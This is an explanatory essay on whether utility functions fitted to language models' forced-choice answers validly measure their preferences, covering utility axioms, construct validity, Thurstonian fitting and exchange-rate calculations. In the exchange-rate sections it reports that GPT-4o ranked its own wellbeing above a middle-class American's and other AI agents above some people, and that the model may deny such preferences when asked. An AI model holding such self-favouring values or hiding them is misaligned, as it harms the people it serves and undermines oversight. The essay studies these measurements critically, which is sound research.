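# Are utility functions elicited from language models valid measures of their preferences?

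## What is a utility function, and what would make it a valid measure?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists have long used utility functions to describe how people choose. More recently, AI researchers have begun to fit them to the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to report the fitted numbers as what a model values. To judge such a report, we need both the mathematics of utility, which establishes when choices can yield such numbers, and psychologists' theory of testing, which covers when a number measures what its author takes it to measure.

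*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o two outcomes at a time and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. In this format, called forced choice, the model had to reply "A" or "B" and could not express indifference or decline. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, counted the answers and fitted a utility to every outcome. Some outcomes named a number of lives in a particular country, so the researchers could calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. For GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same fitted utility as one life in Japan. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

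The ten-to-one figure may accurately summarize GPT-4o's answers to that prompt. Mazeika and colleagues go further, concluding from such figures that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that these may guide what the models do.

### From choices to numbers

A preference is a disposition to rank one outcome above another. Utility theory places two conditions on a collection of preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or holds them equally good. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that meet both conditions coherent.

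For a finite list of outcomes, these two axioms are enough to produce a utility function. Suppose someone prefers $5,000 to a pet parrot, and the parrot to nothing. Each outcome's score is the number of outcomes on the list that it matches or beats, counting itself, so the money gets 3, the parrot 2 and nothing 1. This method also works for 500 outcomes. It fails if the preferences run in a circle, because three numbers can't each be larger than the next all the way round.

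The construction also requires ties to be transitive, so if x and y are equally good, and y and z are equally good, then x and z must be equally good. Someone who is indifferent between any two amounts one dollar apart but prefers $6,000 to $5,000 has no circular preferences, yet violates this condition.

Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent only the order of the preferences. The numbers 100, 99 and −7 would represent the same preferences equally well, as would any other three numbers in descending order. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal. It shows that getting the parrot is preferred to getting nothing, but not by how much.

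In principle, an exchange rate requires only the order of the utilities. "Ten American lives are equal in utility to one Japanese life" describes a tie, and any relabelling that keeps the order also keeps the ties. In practice, to estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues drew a logarithmic curve through the utilities they had fitted for different quantities of each good, and the shape of that curve depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

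John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, gave the gaps between utilities a meaning by using lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. They required preferences over lotteries to be complete and transitive too, and the usual modern form of their theorem adds two more axioms, independence and continuity. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If you prefer the parrot to nothing, you should also prefer a coin toss between the parrot and $5,000 to a coin toss between nothing and $5,000. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y.

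These axioms give us a way to measure utility. We assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which you are indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. If 30% is the smallest chance of $5,000 for which you would swap the parrot, the parrot's utility is 0.3. Independence then ensures that you rank all other lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible outcomes.

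Only the zero point and unit of the resulting scale are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying 0, 0.3 and 1 by ten and then adding ten gives 10, 13 and 20, which predict the same choices. "Twice as good" still has no meaning on such a scale, but ratios of gaps are meaningful. The step from the parrot to the money is 7/3 of the step from nothing to the parrot in both versions. Economists call this kind of utility cardinal.

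Researchers rarely use that procedure to get the utilities they report for language models. Mazeika and colleagues derived their scale from how often a model picked one outcome over another, using a statistical assumption about noise. To check the scale, they included gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" among the options, fitted a utility to each gamble, and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. This is evidence that the differences between utilities on the fitted scale have some meaning, at least for the larger models.

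These theorems show that someone whose choices meet the axioms chooses as if maximising a utility function. They don't require the chooser to consult any numbers, and they don't show how the chooser arrives at those choices.

They also leave open where the preferences come from. A researcher can observe what someone chooses when something is at stake, which gives revealed preferences, or ask which outcome the person prefers, which gives stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues mostly use stated preferences. A model that replies "A" to an offer of $5,000 receives no money, and its answers about lives in Japan or the United States don't affect anyone there. Forced choice can also hide gaps in a ranking. A chooser may be unable to rank two outcomes and yet not regard them as equal, but the model's reply is recorded as a letter either way.

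### What psychologists ask of a test

Psychologists faced this kind of problem with tests for anxiety and intelligence, because they had no independent instrument to check the tests against. Cronbach and Meehl gave the problem its standard form in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They called the unobserved property that a test is supposed to measure a construct, which they defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Applying this idea to a language model requires postulating an attribute of the model, in this case its preferences.

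Their main example shows how much a tester adds by interpreting a score. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly; 0 means no linear relation.) If the tester only wants to forecast sweating, the coefficient and a description of the study are enough. If the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations matter too, because the students who sweat may be the academically ambitious ones.

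Cronbach and Meehl sketch the kind of further evidence that could help choose between these explanations. In their example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It shows almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result settles the matter, but of the competing explanations, only a theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern.

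If fitted utilities predict which letter a model will give in comparisons that the researchers kept out of the fitting, that shows only that the model's answers are predictable. "GPT-4o values Japanese lives more" is one interpretation of those answers, but the model may instead be reproducing a pattern in its training text or following a quirk of the question.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a measure is valid. A measure is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when it should. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same construct, and discriminant validity if it distinguishes that construct from others it might be confused with, as the anxiety test had to distinguish anxiety from ambition. It has predictive validity if it forecasts behaviour that the construct should influence.

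Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and convergent validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and convergent validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. They insisted on different methods because every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it, and the method can easily have the larger effect. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have captured mostly what children thought of one another in general.

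A test can also be invalid because it correlates too strongly with tests of other things. Campbell and Fiske's example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence" whose memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. Each part correlated at least as strongly with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness (0.31 to 0.48), so the test did not measure a separate social ability.

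A preference measure for language models needs the same protection. If a model's utilities closely match its estimate of what most people would choose, they may reflect its knowledge of people rather than its own preferences.

Language models show something like the courtesy result. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), researchers asked Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, for the highest yearly tax it would accept in each of nine scenarios. Its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. When they asked the question as a yes-or-no referendum, Haiku voted yes at $3,000 every time, even though the referendum gave it a lower income. Its answers to the open question were also 2.8 times as high when the researchers let it reason first. That difference could be treated as a matter of reliability or of convergent validity, depending on how different one thinks the two versions of the question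 are.

There is no gold standard for a model's preferences, but Cronbach and Meehl point out that there was none for temperature either. People first judged temperature by touch and noticed that a mercury column roughly tracked what they felt. They then found that the column gave far more regular results, for instance for melting points, and eventually a theory of heat explained why. By then the thermometer had replaced touch as the standard. It earned trust because its readings consistently agreed with other observations, and utilities fitted to a model's answers could earn trust in the same way.

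### How noise limits agreement

Unreliable measures agree poorly even when they measure the same thing. The size of this effect is easy to calculate using the idea of a true score, the average a measure would give over endless repetitions. With people, these repetitions have to be imagined, because people remember earlier tests. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (online copy 2017), Borsboom recalls a lecturer who introduced the idea by announcing that he was going to brainwash people between tests. With a language model, researchers can repeat the question in a fresh conversation that carries nothing over from the last one.

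The attenuation formula, which Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman, then reads:

observed correlation = correlation of the true scores × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A personality study computes the correlation across people, but for a single model we would compute it across outcomes, each with a utility from both methods. Suppose the methods have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Even if their true scores agree perfectly, we should not expect the observed correlation to exceed the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.60 would therefore indicate close to perfect agreement. An observed correlation of 0.30 would imply a true-score correlation of about 0.47, so noise alone would not explain the disagreement between the methods.

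A weak correlation between elicited utilities and a model's behaviour could mean that the utilities measure the wrong thing, or just that one of the two measures is noisy. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they report how reliable each measure is.

Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging repeated measurements, which are easy to collect from a computer program. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which Ellis uses to calculate the effect of lengthening a test, averaging four comparable repetitions raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8. That would raise the ceiling in the example from 0.63 to 0.80.

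Deciding what counts as a repetition is harder. Ellis lists agreement between test items, between raters and between occasions, and deliberately doesn't choose one. For a language model, a repetition could be running the identical prompt again, swapping the order of the two options, or rewording the question. A model might give the same letter a hundred times when the prompt is identical, but a different letter when it is paraphrased. A coefficient computed from identical prompts would then look excellent, and averaging over more of them would not remove the effect of the wording.

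### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this framework as an account of what validity is. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They treat everything else as evidence about whether those two conditions hold. They conclude that research on validity should study the process by which the attribute affects the score, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes. For a language model, that process is the computation between reading two options and producing a letter.

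Borsboom's dissertation gives the argument at greater length. On his reading, Cronbach and Meehl count a test as valid when its correlations with other tests match the relations a theory predicts between the constructs, whether or not those constructs are real. Borsboom finds this incoherent, because he cannot see how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if there are no attitudes. He also thinks psychological theories are far too loose to identify anything by its relations alone, since many things besides intelligence correlate positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour.

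Borsboom accepts the odd-sounding consequences that validity does not come in degrees and that unreliability has no direct bearing on it. An unreliable thermometer, for example, still measures temperature, but badly.

The dispute matters for utility functions because the representation theorems belong to a tradition in which measuring means representing observed relations by numbers, and measurement succeeds once the numbers fit. By that standard, a model's choices only need to be coherent enough for its utility function to count as measured. Borsboom objects, "Scales represent relations, they do not cause relations." If researchers construct a utility function from a model's choices, they cannot then cite it as the reason for those choices. They need independent grounds for thinking that something in the model produced the choices.

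Whether the test is valid depends largely on what "preference" means. If a preference is only the tendency to answer "A" to this prompt, the test is valid by definition, but the result is of little interest. Borsboom makes the same point about intelligence. If intelligence is equated with the true score on an IQ test, the test measures it perfectly, but every other test then defines a different intelligence. The claim that GPT-4o values some lives above others is interesting because it seems to imply that the same ranking would show up under other questions and in other tasks.

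Cronbach and Meehl's approach is more practical because researchers can use it to decide which studies to run, whereas Borsboom concedes that claims about existence are hard to prove or refute. But his demand that the attribute exist matters more for language models than for people. Language models may have no preferences to measure, whereas hardly anyone doubts that people have them, so even a poor test of human preferences is usually a test of something real.

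### Coherent choices and measured preferences

Whether a model's choices obey the axioms is a separate question from whether the numbers fitted to those choices measure a preference. Researchers can test the axioms from the choices alone, by counting cycles and checking how well the fitted utilities predict new comparisons. To test whether the numbers measure a preference, they have to look beyond that set of choices to other wordings, other methods and other behaviour.

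A utility function can fit a model's elicited choices well without matching its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first repeated the standard elicitation procedure with seven language models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the comparisons left out of the fitting, and 88.9% in the worst combination. The models' choices also passed checks for transitivity. However, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and what the models did in behavioural experiments.

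A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet makes complete and transitive choices, so a utility function would predict every one of them, even though the program wants nothing. Someone can also have preferences that no utility function fits exactly. A tired flat-hunter may prefer the first of three similar flats to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, but she would still take any of them over a prison cell.

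## How are utilities recovered from a language model's choices?

Mazeika and colleagues derive a model's utilities from a very large number of one-letter answers. To do this, they had to decide which questions to ask, how often to ask each one, and how to treat conflicting answers. They describe these decisions in most detail in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

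### Asking for one letter

The experiment started with a curated list of 500 outcomes, each a short piece of text. Some are things that "you" receive, such as a kayak, a horse, $10 or $500,000. Others are jobs and chores, such as becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending six hours helping an author revise a novel. Still others are events in the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, or a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan.

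The forced-choice prompt introduces the two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world". Taken literally, it requires the model to compare a world in which it observes that it receives, say, a kayak with a world in which it observes something else, rather than to respond to an offer of a kayak. The model has to fill in everything the two descriptions leave out.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then draws the answer at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always gives the most probable answer. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the same question can get different answers. They asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded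 the share of answers that favoured each outcome.

The researchers swapped the order of the options because models sometimes choose the same letter regardless of which outcome it stands for. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 case into a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. In support, they report that averaging makes the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting new comparisons across a wide range of models. But a model that wavers between the two outcomes in either order could also produce a 50–50 split, and the averaged answers can't distinguish the two patterns.

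### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so collecting 20 answers per pair would take about 2.5 million answers from every model. Mazeika and colleagues instead asked about roughly 2N log₂ N pairs, where N is the number of outcomes. With 500 outcomes, that makes 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, and about 179,000 answers. A good sorting algorithm can put N items in order with about half as many comparisons, N log₂ N, provided the answers never conflict.

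The researchers chose the pairs in rounds. In the first round, they paired outcomes at random so that each appeared in two comparisons, and they fitted provisional utilities to the answers. In each later round, they looked for unused pairs whose outcomes had similar provisional utilities (the closest 10%) and had appeared in few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%). They asked about a batch of up to 500 such pairs, filling the batch with random pairs if too few qualified, and then refitted the utilities. They stopped when they reached their limit on comparisons.

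Many chess tournaments similarly match players whose scores are close, because organisers learn little from a game between a grandmaster and a beginner. Mazeika and colleagues report that choosing pairs of options this way gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, for the same number of questions.

As an optional last step, researchers can refit the utilities with predicted answers added to the data. If the provisional fit predicts the model's choice with enough confidence for a pair the model wasn't asked about, they can treat the prediction as an answer. These "pseudolabels" contain no new information about the model, so they can only reinforce what the fit already implied.

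### The Thurstonian model

A language model asked 20 times to choose between x and y might pick x 15 times. If x simply had a higher utility than y, we would expect the model to pick x every time. To allow for this variation, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed the idea in the 1920s to put people's judgements on a scale.

In a Thurstonian model, each outcome has a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single utility. Each time the chooser compares outcomes x and y, it answers as if it drew one utility from each outcome's curve and picked the outcome with the higher draw. This is a statistical description of the answers, so GPT-4o need not actually draw random utilities for it to be useful.

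Mazeika and colleagues assume that the two draws are independent. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Outcome x wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer adjusts the 500 means and 500 standard deviations until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the recorded ones. When people quote an outcome's "utility", they are quoting its mean.

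Suppose every σ is 1 and x's mean is 1 higher than y's. The formula gives Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, so x should win roughly 15 times out of 20. If y's mean is also 1 higher than z's, y should beat z at the same rate. The gap between x and z is then 2, so x should beat z with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 92%. We can make this prediction before asking the model to compare x and z, then test it. If the model picks x only 12 times out of 20, these utilities have failed to describe its choices, even though x still beats z and the choices don't form a cycle.

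A wider range of predictions is possible when the standard deviations can vary, as they do in the actual fit. If y's bell curve is very wide, its mean must be far below x's and far above z's to produce the two 76% results, and the prediction for x against z approaches 100%. Other combinations of standard deviations give lower predictions, though never below 76%. The fit still constrains the predictions because each outcome has just one mean and one standard deviation for all its comparisons, about 36 on average.

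As with the scale built from lotteries, the zero point and unit are arbitrary. The size of a gap between two utilities is meaningful only relative to the noise, so it measures how consistently the model picks one outcome over the other.

A preference can be consistent but weak. Almost anyone will take $11 over $10 every time without caring much about the extra dollar. If that were the only comparison, the fit would push the two utilities infinitely far apart, because no finite gap predicts a choice rate of 100%. Comparisons with other options limit the gap. If $10 and $11 are each chosen over a coffee mug about equally often, their utilities can't be very different.

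The assumption of independent draws can also make the estimated gaps between utilities too large. Whatever makes $10 look attractive on one occasion probably makes $11 look attractive too, so their draws should rise and fall together. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, the real gap is 0.5, and the draws have a correlation of 0.9. The model then chooses $11 about 87% of the time. A researcher who assumes independence would infer a gap of about 1.6 from that figure, roughly three times the real one. Other comparisons would again correct some of this error, but how much depends on which pairs the researchers asked about.

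### How coherent the answers were

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. All date from 2024 or earlier and range from small versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 2. For comparison, the researchers also ran it on a random chooser that answered "A" or "B" with equal probability.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random chooser |
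|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Probability of a cycle among three outcomes | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Held-out accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Confidence is the share of answers that went to the outcome chosen more often in a pair. The random chooser averages about 59%, not 50%, because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten. Mazeika and colleagues use confidence as a stand-in for completeness, since a model that seldom splits its answers has ranked most pairs. They acknowledge that a decisive model's preferences could still be arranged arbitrarily, so they next examined transitivity.

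The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them form a cycle. They write that this probability falls below 1% for the largest models, but their own result for GPT-4o is about 2.5% (reported as a base-10 logarithm of −1.61). Their figure of 33% for a random chooser is also slightly odd, because three fair coin tosses produce a cycle only 25% of the time. The difference may come from how they treated ties. Despite both discrepancies, GPT-4o's answers contain far fewer cycles than random ones do.

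Held-out accuracy is the broadest of these tests. The researchers left randomly chosen pairs out of the fitting, then checked whether the outcome with the higher mean utility was the one the language model had picked more often. It was for 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out pairs. The test has to use held-out pairs because even a random chooser's answers can be fitted with utilities, since 1,000 adjustable numbers will always fit some of the noise, but those utilities are useless for predicting new answers.

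The accuracy score ignores how strongly the utilities favor one option. If they imply that the model will choose x over y 51% of the time and it chooses x every time, the pair counts as a success. A score of 92% is therefore much better evidence for the order of the utilities than for the gaps between them, and exchange rates depend on the gaps. The lottery tests that Mazeika and colleagues ran are more relevant to the gaps. The fitting also concentrates on close contests, while the random test pairs include many easy choices, such as one between an asteroid strike and a ceramic mug.

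Across the 23 models, all three measures improve with general ability. Mazeika and colleagues describe coherence as emerging "with scale", but their charts plot it against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rather than against model size. MMLU scores have a correlation of 0.76 with held-out accuracy and 0.87 with confidence.

### Does coherence persist in newer models?

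These models were about two years old by late 2026. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman repeated the elicitation on seven newer models for *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the 2026 study whose average held-out accuracy was 94.4%. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus, but left out the most advanced models of the time because of the cost.

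They fitted utilities separately in four domains of 136 to 168 outcomes each, and held out 5% of the pairs in each domain (459 to 701 pairs).

| Domain | Mean held-out accuracy | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| People of different religions | 0.986 | 0.976 to 1.000 |
| Animals | 0.937 | 0.916 to 0.959 |
| People of different countries | 0.934 | 0.891 to 0.952 |
| US policies | 0.921 | 0.889 to 0.958 |

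The perfect score belongs to MiMo V2.5 Pro on religions. The lowest, 0.889, belongs to both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5 9B on policies.

Much of the accuracy in the religion domain probably comes from a simple preference for saving more people. Each outcome there combines a religion with a number of people saved, and for all seven models the three highest-ranked outcomes each save 1,000 people while the three lowest each save one. Within a single religion, species or country, utility almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. A model that always prefers to save more people will make many predictable choices regardless of how it ranks the religions. Accuracy is lowest for the policies, which don't include a number of people saved, although 92% is still far above chance.

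Zhou and Ackerman also elicited the choices at temperature 0, which affects the gaps between utilities. They describe this as matching the original protocol, but Mazeika and colleagues report a temperature of 1.0 for most of their experiments. At temperature 0, repeating the same question should return the same letter. Each pair then scores 0 or 1 if the model chooses the same outcome in both orders, and ½ if swapping the options changes the outcome it chooses. The size of a utility gap therefore has to come from conflicts between choices on different pairs, because repeated answers to the same question no longer vary.

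A different research team has thus also found coherence in this sense, using different models, outcomes and temperature. The method is also still in use. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, where most of the original team worked, runs an online dashboard that builds on the exchange-rate calculation and covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek.

### Calculating an exchange rate

For their exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that each state a quantity of some good, such as lives in one country. They elicited choices and fitted utilities as before. For each good they then fitted a curve,

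U(N) = a·ln N + b

where N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a controls how fast utility rises with quantity. Each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69a, whether the number of lives goes from one to two or from 500 to 1,000.

The elicitation does not require the utilities to follow such a curve, but Mazeika and colleagues report that the fit is often very close. They exclude any good whose fit has a mean squared error above 0.05.

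Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If both goods have the same slope, N₁ units of the first match N₂ units of the second when

a·ln N₁ + b₁ = a·ln N₂ + b₂

and rearranging gives

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

Suppose one unit of the second good has a utility 0.5 higher than one unit of the first. If a is 1, the exchange rate is exp(0.5), so 1.65 units of the first good match one unit of the second. If a is 0.1, the rate is exp(5), and it takes 148 units.

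In both cases, the utility of one unit of the second good is 0.5 higher than that of one unit of the first. With standard deviations of 1, the model picks the second good over the first about 64% of the time when offered one unit of each. The cases differ in how much the model responds to quantity. When a is 0.1, multiplying the number of lives by 2.7 adds only 0.1 to the utility, so it takes a great many extra lives to close the gap.

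A ten-to-one exchange rate requires a gap of 2.3a. If the slope a is 0.1, the gap is 0.23, and at equal numbers the model would pick the favoured country only about 56% of the time. An alarming exchange rate can therefore mean either that a model strongly favours one group over another, or that it slightly favours one group and its choices depend little on the numbers. Readers need the slope as well as the ratio to tell which is true.

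Slopes do seem to vary a good deal in practice. Zhou and Ackerman didn't calculate exchange rates, but they list the highest and lowest utilities for every model, and a few of these are enough for rough estimates. For MiMo V2.5 Pro, saving one human had a utility of 2.17 and saving 60 humans had a utility of 2.69, in a domain where most of the alternatives were animals. That gives a slope of about 0.13. In the religion domain, going from one Muslim to 1,000 raised the same model's utility by more than 4, for a slope of about 0.6. A gap of 0.5 would translate into a rate of about 50 to 1 at the lower slope and a little over 2 to 1 at the higher one. (The two domains have separate utility scales, so the slopes aren't strictly comparable.)

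When the slope is shallow, the calculation can also extrapolate far beyond the data. For Qwen3.6 Plus, saving one cockroach had a utility of −2.49, saving 60 cockroaches −1.94, and saving one human 2.15. A logarithmic curve through the two cockroach figures reaches the human's utility at about a quadrillion cockroaches. The questions seem to have asked about no more than 60 animals, so the quadrillion comes from the shape of the curve rather than from any choice the model made.

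A small a magnifies errors in the same way. A good can stay within the 0.05 limit even if its curve typically misses the individual utilities by 0.22. The curve should be more accurate than that, because it averages over several quantities. But if b were wrong by 0.22, the exchange rate would be wrong by 25% when a is 1 and by a factor of nine when a is 0.1.

The formula also holds only if the slopes are equal, but Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate slope for each good. When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. Suppose the first good has a slope of 0.5, the second has a slope of 0.6, and the gap between single units is still 0.5. One unit of the second good then matches 2.7 units of the first, but 1,000 units of the second match about 10,800 of the first, or nearly 11 for each unit. To get a single figure, Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions,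 so that if one Japanese life matches ten American lives, one American life matches a tenth of a Japanese life. This figure is easier to report, but it doesn't show whether the rate changes with quantity.

### What the rates were for GPT-4o

The ten-to-one figure for American and Japanese lives comes from this calculation, which covers eleven countries. GPT-4o's rates put lives in Nigeria highest, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, the blogger Arctotherium, who later reran the analysis on newer models, puts the full spread at roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. Mazeika and colleagues also compared lives by religion and found that about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life.

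In another set of outcomes, named individuals gained extra years of healthy life. GPT-4o's exchange rates placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, a ranking Mazeika and colleagues describe as selfish. The rates also placed other AI agents' wellbeing above that of some people, including Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin.

The chart of these individual rates has an axis that runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, but in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues publish for GPT-4o, the quantities run only from about a tenth of a healthy year to about ten years. GPT-4o can't have chosen directly between quantities that differ by a factor of more than about 100, so any more extreme rate comes from extending the curves.

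They conclude from these results that models have "deeply ingrained biases and unexpected priorities". The order of the countries is better supported than the ratios between them, because it depends less on the slope. If the curves have equal slopes, changing that shared slope alters every ratio but not the order.

### The limitations they acknowledge

Mazeika and colleagues regard their political experiments as proofs of concept because they used language models to simulate human participants, including politicians and a citizens' assembly. This limitation doesn't affect the exchange rates for lives, which come from GPT-4o's own answers.

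They also accept that utilities fit some moral views badly. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person whatever the benefits would have to give killing an infinitely negative utility, which conflicts with the continuity axiom. They conclude that utilities are necessary for a complete account of value but not sufficient. In a forced choice, though, a model that holds such a rule still has to answer "A" or "B", and the fitted utility of the forbidden act will be finite.

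The remaining limitation they give applies directly to the outcomes about lives. The outcomes describe observations, and how good an observation is depends on what one would otherwise have expected. The prompt gives no common baseline, so each model has to assume its own. In their example, a model that already believes someone has cured cancer may give a low utility to the observation "cancer has been cured", because it would change nothing. We would be wrong to infer that the model cares little about cancer.

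Mazeika and colleagues raise differing baselines mainly as a problem for comparing models, but a single model's baseline can also differ between outcomes. Suppose each outcome is that a certain number of people in some country are saved from a terminal illness. If a model assumes that American patients would probably have received good treatment anyway, saving them is a smaller improvement over its baseline than saving the same number of Nigerians. The model could then rank the Nigerian outcome higher while valuing every life equally.

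They report "little empirical distortion" from the missing baseline and suggest that future work study it. However, a distortion that is small on the utility scale could still matter for exchange rates. If a is 0.1, a difference in assumed baselines that shifts one country's utilities by 0.1 multiplies its exchange rate by 2.7.

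## What does a good fit show about the model?

Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers correctly predict 92% of new comparisons, so the answers clearly follow some pattern. Mazeika and colleagues use results like this to argue that language models have values. Their argument has three steps:

1. The model's choices are coherent, or nearly so.
2. A utility function can represent any coherent set of choices.
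3. The model therefore has values, and these shape its output.

The experiments support the first step, and the second is a theorem. The third step doesn't follow from them, because it is a claim about causes. At the start of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues use a chart to contrast the view that biased training data shape AI outputs with their own finding that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization". They claim less in an appendix, where they describe utilities as "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold", but this assumes that the agent holds some. The conclusion is also slightly milder in the NeurIPS version, which omits "genuine" from the first version's statement that the findings suggested "genuine internal utilities".

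### A program that counts letters

Imagine a program that always picks the option with more letters, ignores digits, and splits its answers evenly when the counts match. Here is how it would rank some of the outcomes from the experiment:

| Outcome | Letters |
|---|---|
| An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation | 46 |
| Global poverty rates decline by 10% | 27 |
| You receive a ceramic coffee mug | 27 |
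| You receive a horse | 16 |
| You receive $500,000 | 10 |

A program that always picks the option with more letters also makes complete and transitive choices, as the alphabetical program does, and the number of letters is a perfect utility function for them. Swapping the order of the options never changes its choice, so it passes that check more cleanly than GPT-4o does. It would also favour people from the United States over people from Japan, however many of each the question mentioned, because digits contain no letters. Yet nobody would say that the program values letters or the outcomes it picks, such as asteroid strikes.

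One possible reply is that the letter-counting program would fail the lottery test, which larger language models do fairly well on. The gamble "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" contains 16 letters, a number unrelated to the average utility of its two prizes. But a spreadsheet formula that ranks cash gambles by their average payout would pass the test, even though a spreadsheet doesn't want money.

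GPT-4o's ranking does make far more sense than the program's. A chooser that ranks falling poverty above an asteroid strike at least appears to care about something. But that impression comes from the content of the ranking, and the quality of the fit adds nothing to it. A system that only knew what people like would also produce a sensible ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues could also use a narrow definition of values. They write that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense", and if that only means making coherent choices, the third step of the argument is valid. But then the letter-counting program also has values, and the conclusion gives us no reason to expect any particular behavior from a model outside the questionnaire.

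Mazeika and colleagues were partly arguing against the view that the preferences of AI systems are random and meaningless. They compared GPT-4o with a random chooser and showed that its answers are too coherent to be random, but many things other than values could produce that coherence.

### Why a wide list makes high accuracy easy

The 500 outcomes range from a coffee mug to the devastation of the Earth, so fitted utilities could predict even a very crude chooser's choices well. Suppose the chooser can only sort outcomes into six equally large grades, from terrible to wonderful. It always picks the outcome with the higher grade and tosses a coin if the grades match. Two random outcomes have different grades about five times in six. Fitted utilities would predict all of those choices, and half of the rest by luck. The held-out accuracy would be 5/6 + 1/12, or about 92%, the same as GPT-4o's.

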